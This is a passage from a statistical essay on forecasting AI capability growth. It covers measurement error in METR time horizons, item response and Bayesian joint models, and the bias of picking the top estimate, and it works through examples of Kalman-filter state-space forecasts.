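where $p_j(t)$ is the chance that system $j$ succeeds at a task of human length $t$, $\alpha_j$ is the system's ability and $\beta$ is the common slope. The function $f$ is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which they allowed to rise or stay level but not to fall. They also fitted a fuller item response model. In it, each task has its own difficulty, which can differ from the value that $f$ gives for its length, and repeated attempts at a task can be correlated.

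Both models did better than the baseline on all 12 measures when predicting each of five groups of task families from the other four. Most of the gain was for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. These horizons lie in the range from 2 to 30 minutes where $f$ is nearly flat, so a small change in estimated ability produces a large change in the estimated horizon. Some of the new estimates in this range fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems the curves nearly coincide, so this result gives more reason to doubt the estimated horizon of GPT-4 than that of Opus 4.6.

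After rescaling, the abilities $\alpha_j$ from the fuller model match METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than that model's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its minutes and hours are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian think another flat or steep stretch could easily lie beyond the present range of tasks. If so, a forecast of ability could be right but badly wrong when converted to hours.

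### Errors in the human task times

METR also treats the human time for each task as exact when it calculates its intervals. Barry estimated from repeated attempts that 80% of single human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks are listed among the longest because their times came out too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures, which would inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest systems. When Barry capped all task lengths at 8 hours, recent horizons fell by 10 to 15%.

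He also used a technique called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the task times, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. Barry made 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several noise levels and refitted the horizon each time. He then fitted the formula

$$H(\lambda) = H(0)\,e^{b\lambda}$$

where $H(0)$ is the horizon from the actual data and $\lambda$ is the amount of added noise, with $\lambda = 1$ meaning as much again as the data already contain. Setting $\lambda = -1$ gives an estimate of the horizon without noise. For Opus 4.6 this was 7 hours and 38 minutes, 36% below the original figure. With only the private tasks it was 5 hours and 20 minutes, which is almost exactly the lower limit of METR's interval.

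The extrapolation is fragile. Doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%, and Barry could not rule out any true correction from zero to 60%. The correction to the 50% horizon was small for systems before Opus 4.5.

Leaving out failed human attempts biases the horizons in the opposite direction. METR excludes them because, according to Kwa, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But if someone works on a task for six hours without finishing, that is some evidence that the task takes more than six hours. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account in the November 2026 reanalysis, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. This increase is about as large as Barry's noise correction, so it is unclear whether the published horizons are too high or too low on balance.

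ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty about human times when estimating the horizons, which made their intervals 14% wider. For Opus 4.6, this would raise the standard error from 0.93 doublings to about 1.06. Because variances add, a new source of error about half as large as the existing error widens the total by only about 14%.

### Errors that AI systems share

Many of these errors affect all AI systems about equally, so they shift the level of the trend but leave the doubling time almost unchanged. METR's conventions for human times are an example. Its testers are skilled professionals, but Kwa notes that top engineers would be faster, so using their times would shorten every horizon. Using the arithmetic mean of the human times instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the horizons by about 25%.

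The choice of tasks also produces errors that systems partly share. If METR's four-hour tasks happen to be unusually easy, all systems near that level look better than they should. Kwa therefore considers comparisons between systems somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. METR's published intervals don't show how much more precise, because METR redraws the tasks separately for each system. To estimate this, a forecaster could use each redrawn set of tasks for all systems, or fit a joint Bayesian model of their abilities.

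An error in METR's task lengths that varies with length does not cancel completely from estimates of growth. It matters little over the whole trend, because METR's tasks cover a range of about 10,000 to 1, or 13 doublings. If METR's lengths were right for the shortest tasks but twice too long for the longest, total growth would be wrong by one doubling in 13. The same error is serious over a short period. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon rose from 2 hours to 12, or 2.6 doublings. If METR's lengths were right at 2 hours but twice too long at 12, real growth was only 1.6 doublings.

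Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts. ErnestScribbler identified a possible related bias, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth rate would be higher than the estimate.

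### The newest systems

METR's existing tasks cannot reliably measure the best systems of late 2026, because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Some analysts instead convert scores on a capability index into hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes one such estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and concluded that the most powerful available systems could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

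The rule of about five index points per doubling gives a similar answer. GPT-6 Astra is 16 points above GPT-5, whose horizon was 3.6 hours, so the rule puts its horizon 3.2 doublings higher, at 33 hours. The agreement is weak evidence, because both estimates extend a relationship from systems METR could measure to systems it cannot. The result is also sensitive to the number of points per doubling. At four points, GPT-6 Astra would have a horizon of 57 hours, and at six points, about 23 hours.

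In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. They model an index called MCI as well as time horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities but weaker results on work that requires judgment. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

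The much longer tasks in the update should help to set an upper bound on ability again. The judgment tasks test something the old set barely covered, but tasks that every system fails don't distinguish between systems any more than tasks that every system passes. Until some systems succeed at designing evaluations, that test can show that current systems are below the required level but not how far below.

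### What the intervals leave out

A measured horizon depends on elicitation, meaning how well the testers draw out what an AI system can do. METR runs each system inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. It chooses and adjusts the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, and it checks whether the system had a large enough text budget. When METR switched to new testing software and repeated the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's fell from 94 to 78, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the enlarged task set, the horizons of the three systems METR compared hardly changed. These differences are smaller than the error from the choice of tasks, but inadequate elicitation can only make a system look weaker than it is.

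The most capable systems may also be missing from the data. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of them, and companies use new systems internally before releasing them. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) reports that METR, in its investigation of Anthropic, saw test scores for three internal systems that were better than those of any publicly available system. Anthropic finished training these three systems between July and October 2026, according to the Indian Express. A forecast based on public systems therefore starts some months behind the frontier.

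The same investigation shows how judgment can widen a statistical interval. The index scores alone gave an acceleration of 1.5 to 2.8 times. Rodriguez gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times for Anthropic's actual progress on tasks that are easy to measure.

METR's test may also not measure what matters. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and none involves working with other people. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Companies can train on any task that a program can grade, so he suspects that a test made of such tasks will tend to overstate performance elsewhere unless it is more realistic than the companies' own training tasks. He also doubts that the measure has a clear meaning for horizons of months or years, because people do most work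 of that length with others.

Witkin, an outside critic, goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. He concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance. That seems too strong. An unrepresentative group of testers would mainly shift the level of METR's estimates, and Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts AI success well across METR's tasks as a whole. But their finding concerns only METR's own tasks, so it does not answer his complaint that those tasks are contrived.

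Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and at high success rates the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. His claim is hard to reconcile with Barry's results, since most of Barry's alternative curves raised the 80% horizons, including some that followed the observed success rates directly. Moss treats the error as a shift in level that would change forecast dates by no more than about a year.

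Data on real work pose the most serious challenge. Google and OpenAI have published success rates for AI systems on internal tasks. Naam uses these to calculate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on capability indices and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Both gaps are about five doublings, which is more than the full width of METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

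Part of the gap may come from the conversion between index points and hours. But on METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, a system from early 2026, has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which is still 15 times OpenAI's figure. Another part comes from the people whose working time sets the scale. METR's testers start each task without background knowledge, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

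If the ratio between test and workplace horizons stayed constant, it would affect the estimated level of ability but not its growth rate. Naam argues that the ratio is increasing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If so, METR's growth rate would be too high for forecasts of real work. Four months of data from one company are not enough to show that the ratio is increasing.

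## Bayesian forecasts that carry present uncertainty forward

A forecaster can let measurement error, uncertain growth and future noise all into a forecast at once by giving every unknown quantity a probability distribution. Let $\theta$ stand for all the unknowns together, meaning the abilities of the AI systems, the difficulties of the tests and the trend coefficients. Let $y$ be the test results so far and $\tilde y$ a future result. The predictive distribution is then

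$$p(\tilde y \mid y) = \int p(\tilde y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta$$

The first factor is the distribution of the future result if a given set of parameter values were true. The second is the posterior, the plausibility of those values given the data. It is proportional to $p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$, the probability of the data under those values times their prior probability. The integral averages the distributions of the future result, weighting each by the plausibility of its parameter values, whereas a plug-in forecast uses only one set of values.

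With hundreds of unknowns nobody can solve the integral exactly, so forecasters simulate it. Software such as Stan or PyMC produces several thousand posterior draws, and the forecaster does the following:

1. Take one draw, with its ability for every system, difficulty for every task and value for every trend coefficient.
2. Extend that draw's trend to the forecast date.
3. Add random future noise, using that draw's own value for the size of the scatter.
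4. If the question is about a published score, simulate the test as well, which adds measurement error.
5. Write down the result, and the date on which the simulated path first passes any threshold of interest.
6. Repeat for the other draws and read off the median, the quantiles and the share of draws past the threshold.

The values in a draw have to be used together, because an error in the latest measurement affects both the level and the growth rate. Sampling the two separately would make the forecast too narrow, as in the worked example.

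Some simulated paths may not reach the threshold within the simulated period. The forecaster must count these as late crossings, because dropping them would make the forecast too early. Future noise tends to make the first crossing earlier, because one unusually good system can pass the threshold before the trend line does.

### Leaving out a step

Skipping step 3 produces a forecast of the trend line instead of future systems. This omission matters most when the latest system has been measured precisely. In the worked example, it lowers the standard deviation only from 1.70 doublings to 1.51, because error in the latest measurement accounts for most of the variance. If that measurement were perfect, the standard deviation would fall from 0.98 to 0.57.

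Fixing the abilities at their posterior means is a different mistake. It removes the measurement error, which in the example reduces 1.70 to 0.98. It can also lead a forecaster who estimates future noise from the scatter of those means to underestimate it, because a model that pulls noisy estimates towards a trend produces means that scatter less than the true abilities do.

### Fitting in two stages or one

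Most published trends come from two separate fits, one to measure each AI system and one to draw the trend. METR estimates each system's time horizon, then fits a straight line to the log horizons by release date. Ho and colleagues estimated abilities by least squares, fitted a line to the record-setting systems, and used a third fit to convert the extended line into hours. Over three years, the confidence interval for their growth rate alone spans 0.66 units of ability, or a factor of 11 in time horizon under their conversion formula. The formula adds further error, because ability explained 85% of the variance in log horizons.

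A straight-line fit to point estimates partly accounts for measurement error, because independent errors add to the scatter around the line and so widen the interval for its slope. But the fit gives precise and imprecise estimates equal weight, and errors shared across systems don't show up in the scatter. Forecasters can carry shared errors through to the growth rate by resampling the tasks many times, each time re-estimating every system's capability on the same resampled tasks and refitting the line.

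A joint model fits abilities and trend together. Suppose that the trend predicts an ability of $\mu$ for a system released on a given date, that true abilities scatter around the trend with standard deviation $\tau$, and that the test gives an estimate $x$ with standard error $s$. If all the distributions are normal, the posterior mean of the system's ability is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(x - \mu)$$

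Shrinkage pulls each estimate towards the trend, and it pulls noisier estimates more strongly. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a standard error of 0.93 doublings. Suppose the trend predicted 7 hours, with a scatter of 0.5 doublings. The joint estimate would then be 7.9 hours, with a standard error of 0.44 doublings. o3, which is measured more precisely, would have nearly three times as much influence on the trend line as Opus 4.6.

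The gain in precision depends on the assumed trend being right. If progress did speed up in early 2026, a joint model with a constant growth rate would attribute part of the acceleration to lucky test results. Joint fitting also leaves every estimate open to revision. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a system's index score can shift slightly when results for other systems are added, so anyone who wants to check a forecast later has to keep the version of the data used to make it.

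### A joint model of METR's data

Moss built a joint model of METR's results on the enlarged task set. Its core is the two-parameter logistic model, a standard tool of educational testing since the 1960s. The chance that AI system $i$ passes task $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta_j (a_i - b_j)}}$$

where $a_i$ is the system's ability, $b_j$ is the task's difficulty and $\delta_j$ is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. METR's own curves have a steepness for each system instead of each task.

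Two further equations connect the model to human working time and to the calendar:

$$b_j = c + \kappa \log t_j + u_j \qquad\qquad a_i = f(x_i) + v_i$$

Here $t_j$ is the human time for the task and $x_i$ is the system's release date. The random term $u_j$ lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and $v_i$ lets systems released on the same day differ in ability. The function $f$ is the trend, and Moss tried four shapes for it. State-space models instead let ability itself follow a random process.

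The random part of difficulty turned out to be large. A task with residual $u_j$ is as hard as a typical task that takes people $e^{u_j/\kappa}$ times as long, and one standard deviation of $u_j$ corresponds to a factor of 4.7. A ten-minute task could easily be as hard for an AI system as a typical 47-minute task. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated difficulty from AI systems' results alone, across several benchmarks, and found that it rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes suggests that this linear relationship is only an approximation.

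Assuming steady exponential growth, Moss's model gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. METR's two-stage estimate of 131 days is also 4.3 months, so joint fitting barely changed the estimated growth rate. Moss thinks his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact. His model could treat each time as another unknown, but he didn't have the individual human results.

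### What an 80% horizon means

Because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, an 80% time horizon can be defined in two ways. Moss's "typical" horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. His "marginal" horizon is the length at which the system has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

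Suppose a system has an 80% chance of passing a one-hour task of average difficulty. Suppose also that half of all one-hour tasks are easier, and it passes those 97% of the time, while the other half are harder by the same amount on the logistic scale, and it passes those 35% of the time. Its chance of passing a random one-hour task is then 66%. Its typical 80% horizon, based on tasks of average difficulty, is an hour, but its marginal 80% horizon, which averages over easier and harder tasks, is shorter. The two definitions agree at 50%, where the gains on easier tasks cancel the losses on harder ones.

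For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's model gave a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. He argued that the marginal figure is the one that matters in practice, and that METR was computing something close to the typical figure.

Kwa and Barry accepted the marginal definition but disputed the description of METR's method. METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks. Because the tasks vary in difficulty, the observed success rate falls more gradually with task length and the fitted curve is shallower, so METR's figure is already close to marginal. Moss withdrew his claim that METR computes the typical horizon, but he still doubted that its figure matches either definition.

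Barry also built a Bayesian model of the data and used the marginal definition. His 80% horizons for the strongest systems were about twice METR's. He suspected that his results differed from Moss's because of the tasks whose human times are only expert estimates. When such an estimate is badly wrong, Moss's model treats the error as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. Barry separated these tasks from the ones people had completed, and defined the horizon for the completed tasks.

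Barry's explanation is plausible, because a tenfold error in a task's recorded length looks exactly like a task that is unusually hard or easy. But Barry was guessing from a quick look at Moss's code, and nobody in the exchange tested the explanation by refitting either model. Moss conceded that, with the public data, estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on the prior. A forecast of when AI systems will be reliable at a given task length therefore also depends heavily on the prior, even if forecasts of the 50% horizon do not.

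### Picking the frontier system

Forecasts of the frontier usually start from the highest estimate, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. A system can come first because it is the best or because error happened to raise its estimate. If several equally able systems have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s$, the highest estimate exceeds their true ability by an average of $0.56s$ for two systems, $1.03s$ for four and $1.54s$ for ten.

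At the start of September 2026, four systems were almost level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, Claude Opus 5 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1. Each score had a 90% interval of about ±3 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the four were equally able and their errors independent, the leader's score would be 1.9 points too high on average. Epoch AI finds that the frontier advances 14 points a year, so an error of that size equals seven weeks of progress.

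The actual bias is probably smaller. Independent errors of 1.8 points would typically spread four equally capable systems over 3.7 points, but these four lie within 1.4. Much of their error may be shared, and shared error would not lift any one system to the top. The scale is one source of shared error, because an error in the distance between the two systems that anchor it stretches or compresses the scores of all later systems.

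A constant bias would raise the estimated level of the frontier without changing its estimated growth rate. But the bias grows when more systems compete or when ability estimates become less precise, as they do near saturation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the benchmark ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. If mid-range scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, one score estimates the ability of a system at 145.4 with a standard error of about 1 point on the index. For a system at 160, the same calculation gives a standard error of 2.3 points, even though scores are less noisy near the ceiling.

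Taking the record within each posterior draw accounts for uncertainty about which system leads, but it doesn't remove the bias. Under flat priors, the draws scatter around estimates that already scatter around the truth, so the maximum is inflated by both sources of noise. In the example of four equal systems, the average record across draws would be 2.6 points too high, compared with 1.9 for the highest point estimate.

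Shrinkage corrects the bias if the model has the right distribution of abilities. When the data suggest that competing systems are nearly equal, a joint model pulls their estimated abilities together, so picking the highest estimate adds little bias. In a correctly specified model, the posterior average of the record matches the true record on average, however many systems compete. However, the model would at first underestimate a real breakthrough in a field of similar systems, and shrinkage cannot remove errors that raise all scores. Epoch AI acknowledges, for example, that developers may publish only their best results, and that relying on those results alone could bias the index.

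Epoch AI's Bayesian index does not shrink its ability estimates towards a trend. It gives every ability the same flat prior, from −50 to 50 on the raw scale, and does not use release dates, developers or computation. This suits an index that people use to look for acceleration, because a prior based on steady growth would partly hide it. A forecaster who starts from the published scores has to account for the selection bias separately.

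### Four abilities instead of one

Barry had also built a Bayesian version of the index before Epoch AI adopted one in November 2026. A September 2026 model extended his approach from one ability to four and placed people on the same scales as AI systems. Its developers added abilities because a single scale cannot fit the results of both groups. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI systems do the opposite.

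In this model, the expected score of test-taker $m$ on benchmark $b$ has the form

$$g_b + (1 - g_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} \lambda_{bk}\,a_{mk} - d_b\Big)$$

where $g_b$ is the score from guessing, $a_{mk}$ is the test-taker's ability on axis $k$, $\lambda_{bk}$ is how much the benchmark draws on that ability, and $d_b$ is its difficulty. The developers named the axes after the benchmarks that define them most clearly: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and an axis of older question-answering tests. The test-takers include nine human tiers, from the average person to committees of experts.

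Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, or about six scores per test-taker. Many arrangements of abilities and loadings fit so little data equally well, and repeated runs of the software produced different ones. The developers therefore added two priors. The first imposed a strict ordering on human test-takers. For example, a domain expert had to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. The second weakly favoured improvement from one release to the next within a family of AI systems, with larger gains over longer gaps. The human ordering alone still left two competing sets of axes, but with both priors all ten runs found the same set.

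Within each posterior draw, the developers measured how fast the frontier's running record had grown over 18 months, then extended that growth until it reached each human tier. They mostly used systems whose abilities the model had estimated precisely, which should limit selection bias, but they also included some recent frontier releases. On fluid intelligence, the frontier was on course to reach domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. On agentic capabilities, it was reaching the skilled generalist at about the time of writing and was on course to pass a committee of experts by mid-2027.

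These dates came with 80% windows; the 95% windows were several years wider, and far wider still on the agentic axis. Even the 95% windows are probably too narrow as forecasts of actual systems, because the procedure appears to extend each draw's record at a constant rate without adding future noise.

Four of the ten runs settled on a second solution, with the same axes but different positions for the human tiers. In this solution, the tiers are much lower on the agentic axis, so AI systems would soon pass all of them, but higher on fluid intelligence, where the frontier had not yet reached the average person. The headline dates use only the other six runs, which agreed with each other. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The six-to-four split does not make the first solution 60% likely, because where a run ends up can depend on where it started. A forecast that carried all the uncertainty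 forward would have to include both solutions.

The developers checked where the observed scores fell within the model's predictive intervals and found too many near the middle, so the intervals were wider than necessary. The check used benchmark scores that the model had been fitted to. It does not show that the crossing dates are reliable, because those depend on sparse human results and on growth continuing at its recent rate.

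### What the priors contribute

A prior has more influence when the data are less informative. In the worked example, two years of data left a standard deviation of 0.57 doublings a year in the growth rate. If those data suggest 3 doublings a year, an analyst whose prior centres on 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, ends up at 2.4, and one whose equally confident prior centres on 4 ends up at 3.6. Their median forecasts for the horizon a year ahead differ by a factor of 2.2. With eight years of data at the same growth rate, the factor would be 1.4.

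A flat prior doesn't avoid the problem, because it is flat only on one scale. If all doubling times from 1 to 12 months are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that doubling takes longer than six and a half months, but that chance is 8% if all rates from 1 to 12 doublings a year are equally likely. The choice of ability scale raises a similar problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of its points. A forecast of steady growth in index points therefore depends partly on the curve Epoch AI used to define them.

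An analyst can measure how much a prior affects the forecasts by refitting the model with wider, narrower and shifted priors. Simulating data from the prior alone shows whether it implies absurd histories, such as horizons that double every week. Comparing the prior with the posterior shows whether the data informed the estimates. When Moss tried a trend that reaches infinite ability on some date, the posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior, so any forecast from that model would have reflected the prior rather than the data.

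Moss had AI coding tools choose the rest of his priors and did not test how much they affected the results, because he expected so much data to outweigh them. That is reasonable for estimating the ability of a system with hundreds of attempts, but less reassuring for forecasting the trend, because thousands of attempts by a couple of dozen systems provide only a couple of dozen points on it.

For some quantities, a Bayesian forecast from sparse data is just the analyst's opinion in mathematical form, and Moss acknowledges that this is true of the 80% horizons. But a plug-in forecast makes stronger assumptions, since it treats its parameters as known exactly. Data can also support a prior. In the four-axis model, the ordering priors improved predictions of left-out scores by 107 units of log predictive score, with an uncertainty of 18, so they captured something real about the test-takers.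 Left-out scores can't test a predicted crossing date in 2028, so the most an analyst can do for that date is publish the forecast under each prior that a reasonable colleague might hold.

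## State-space models of AI progress

The trends in Moss's joint model follow fixed formulas, so a result from 2023 can influence the estimated growth rate for 2026 as strongly as a recent one. A state-space model can treat the growth rate as a hidden quantity, alongside ability, and let it change over time.

The standard version for a growing quantity is the local linear trend. Let $x_t$ be the true time horizon of the best AI systems in quarter $t$, as a base-2 logarithm, let $g_t$ be the growth rate in doublings a quarter, and let $y_t$ be the measured horizon on the same logarithmic scale. Then

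$$x_t = x_{t-1} + g_{t-1} + u_t$$
$$g_t = g_{t-1} + v_t$$
$$y_t = x_t + e_t$$

Ability rises each quarter by the growth rate, plus a shock $u_t$ for a release that is unusually good or bad. The growth rate carries over from one quarter to the next but changes by $v_t$, as it might if developers sharply increased their spending on training. The last equation adds the test error $e_t$, which affects the published number but not the ability of any later system. The three error terms are independent and normally distributed, with variances $q_x$, $q_g$ and $R$.

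If $q_g$ is zero, growth is constant and the model becomes the random walk with drift, plus measurement error. If $q_x$ is also zero, ability lies exactly on a straight line and all the scatter is measurement error. When results are evenly spaced, the oldest and the newest have equal influence on the slope of a fitted straight line. If $q_g$ is positive, the influence of old results on the estimate of current growth fades, and it fades faster when $q_g$ is larger. The forecaster can then detect a change in growth, but has fewer results from which to estimate the new rate.

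### The Kalman filter

Forecasters usually fit such models with the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. *SpecKCast* (2026), which uses it to speed up diffusion models, a class of generative AI, describes it as the exact Bayesian estimator when the equations are linear and the noise is normal. The filter processes one test result at a time:

1. Predict: move the last estimate forward by the estimated growth, and increase its variance to allow for new shocks and uncertain growth. Call the resulting variance $P$.
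2. Compare: subtract the prediction from the new test result. The difference is the surprise, and its expected variance is $P + R$.
3. Weight: calculate $w = P/(P+R)$, the share of the surprise to accept as real.
4. Update: move the estimate by $w$ times the surprise, and multiply its variance by $1-w$.

Suppose the trend predicts a horizon of 6.4 hours, with a variance of 0.5 in squared doublings. The test then gives 12 hours with an error variance of 0.86, the square of the standard error for Claude Opus 4.6. The surprise is $\log_2(12/6.4) = 0.91$ doublings, and its weight is $0.5/1.36 = 0.37$. The estimate rises by 0.33 doublings to about 8.1 hours, and its variance falls to 0.32.

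The test narrowed the 95% interval for the true horizon from 2.5 to 17 hours to 3.8 to 17 hours. The result mostly counts against the low values and hardly changes the upper limit, even though the measured horizon was nearly twice the predicted one. The surprise is not especially large, since under the model such surprises have a standard deviation of 1.17 doublings. Several surprises in the same direction would be better evidence of faster growth than this one jump.

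The weighting is the same as in the shrinkage formula for joint models, but here the updated estimate becomes the starting point for the next prediction. The surprise also changes the estimated growth rate, because a forecaster who underestimated the level has probably underestimated growth too. Suppose the estimated rate was 0.70 doublings a quarter (matching METR's 131-day doubling time), with a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of 0.08 with the predicted level. The weight for growth is $0.08/1.36 = 0.06$. The estimated rate rises to 0.75, which shortens the doubling time to about 121 days.

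Later results can also improve estimates of earlier ability, through a backward pass called smoothing. *Filtering and Smoothing with Score-Driven Models* (Buccheri, Bormetti and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations in which smoothing reduced the average squared error of the filter's estimates by 29 to 39%. Forecasts don't get this benefit because they start from the newest point, which has no later results.

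### How the forecast variance grows

After the update, let $P_x$ be the variance of the current level, $P_g$ the variance of the current growth rate and $C$ their covariance. The variance of the true level $h$ quarters ahead is

$$P_x + 2hC + h^2P_g + hq_x + q_g\,\frac{(h-1)h(2h-1)}{6}$$

The first three terms come from uncertainty about the present and the last two from future noise. $C$ is positive because an error in the latest test result shifts the estimates of level and growth in the same direction.

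The table starts from the end of the worked update, where $P_x = 0.32$, $P_g = 0.035$ and $C = 0.051$. It uses $q_x = 0.16$, as in the earlier one-year example, and $q_g = 0.005$, so over a year the growth rate drifts by about 0.14 doublings per quarter. All columns except the last are in squared doublings.

| Quarters ahead | Current level | Covariance | Current growth rate | Future shocks to level | Future drift in growth | Total variance | Standard deviation (doublings) |
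|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 2.26 | 1.28 | 0.70 | 5.36 | 2.32 |
| 12 | 0.32 | 1.21 | 5.08 | 1.92 | 2.53 | 11.06 | 3.33 |

The median forecast for one year ahead is 65 hours, with a 90% interval from 13 to about 330 hours. Ignoring the covariance would narrow that interval to 15 to 270 hours. At two and three years ahead, uncertainty about the current growth rate contributes most to the forecast variance. The contribution from future drift grows roughly with the cube of the number of years ahead, so it would become the largest after nearly six years.

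Growth of that kind can make long forecasts too wide to be useful. *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model* (2025) describes a related problem in item response models whose abilities change over time, where accumulating variance can exaggerate estimates for later periods. One remedy, which *SpecKCast* uses, is to damp the growth rate by multiplying it by a number slightly below one at each step. With a multiplier of 0.9 each quarter, the growth rate would fall by about a third within a year. For AI, this would mean forecasting a slowdown, unless the forecaster damped only the gap between current growth and a long-run average.

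### When the noise variances are themselves uncertain

The filter's variances are correct only if $q_x$, $q_g$ and $R$ are correct, and the forecaster usually has to estimate at least some of these from the same results. Statisticians therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty about a hidden state. Filtering uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain, given the data so far, if the forecaster knew every fixed parameter exactly, including the noise variances. Parameter uncertainty is the additional error from using estimates instead of the true parameters.

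Buccheri and colleagues combine the two with a formula from Hamilton (1986). Let $\theta$ stand for the fixed parameters and $\hat\theta$ for their estimates. Let $a^\theta$ be the filter's estimate of the state under parameters $\theta$, and $P^\theta$ its variance. The total variance is

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[P^\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(a^\theta - a^{\hat\theta})^2\big]$$

The first term is filtering uncertainty, averaged over plausible parameters, and the second is parameter uncertainty. To calculate them, the forecaster draws many sets of parameters from an approximate normal distribution around the estimates and runs the filter on the real data with each set.

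The second term can be large for AI because $q_g$ largely determines which results count as evidence about current growth. When $q_g$ is near zero, the estimated rate stays close to a long-run figure, such as METR's 131-day doubling time since 2023 (0.70 doublings a quarter). When $q_g$ is large, the estimate moves towards a recent figure, such as the 89-day doubling time since 2024 (1.03 doublings a quarter). If these two rates are equally plausible, the difference between them adds 0.43 to the variance of a one-year forecast and 1.7 to that of a two-year forecast.

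Instead of simulating, as Hamilton did, Ansley and Kohn (1986) calculated how sensitive the state estimate is to a small change in each parameter, then combined these sensitivities with the variances and covariances of the parameter estimates. This is fast, but it assumes that the state estimate responds almost linearly to the parameters. In a short series, the maximum likelihood estimate of a small variance such as $q_g$ is often exactly zero even when the true value is positive. A normal approximation around zero then makes little sense because a variance cannot be negative.

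Rodríguez and Ruiz (2012) used a bootstrap that avoids the normal approximation. The forecaster simulates many artificial series from the fitted model, re-estimates the parameters on each, and runs the filter on the real data with each new set of estimates. The resulting distribution can be skewed, as it should be for a variance. But if the original estimate of $q_g$ is zero, every artificial series has constant growth, so the method can still miss most of the uncertainty about changes in growth.

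A fully Bayesian analysis instead puts a prior on the variances and samples them together with the hidden levels and growth rates. The forecaster can then extend each posterior draw into the future, so the forecast reflects uncertainty about the variances as well as the levels and growth rates. A suitable prior also keeps $q_g$ away from zero. With only a dozen frontier results, the width of a two-year forecast will depend heavily on that prior.

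Buccheri and colleagues tested how much filtering uncertainty matters. They simulated 1,000 series of 4,000 observations from each of four models, estimated the parameters on the first half of each series and checked the 95% intervals on the second half. Intervals that included both filtering and parameter uncertainty contained the true state 94 to 95% of the time, compared with 85 to 88% for intervals that included only parameter uncertainty. For the volatility of ExxonMobil's shares, the corresponding figures were 95% and 69%.

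These tests used 2,000 observations for estimation, so parameter uncertainty was bound to be small. The results don't justify ignoring it when there are only a dozen observations.

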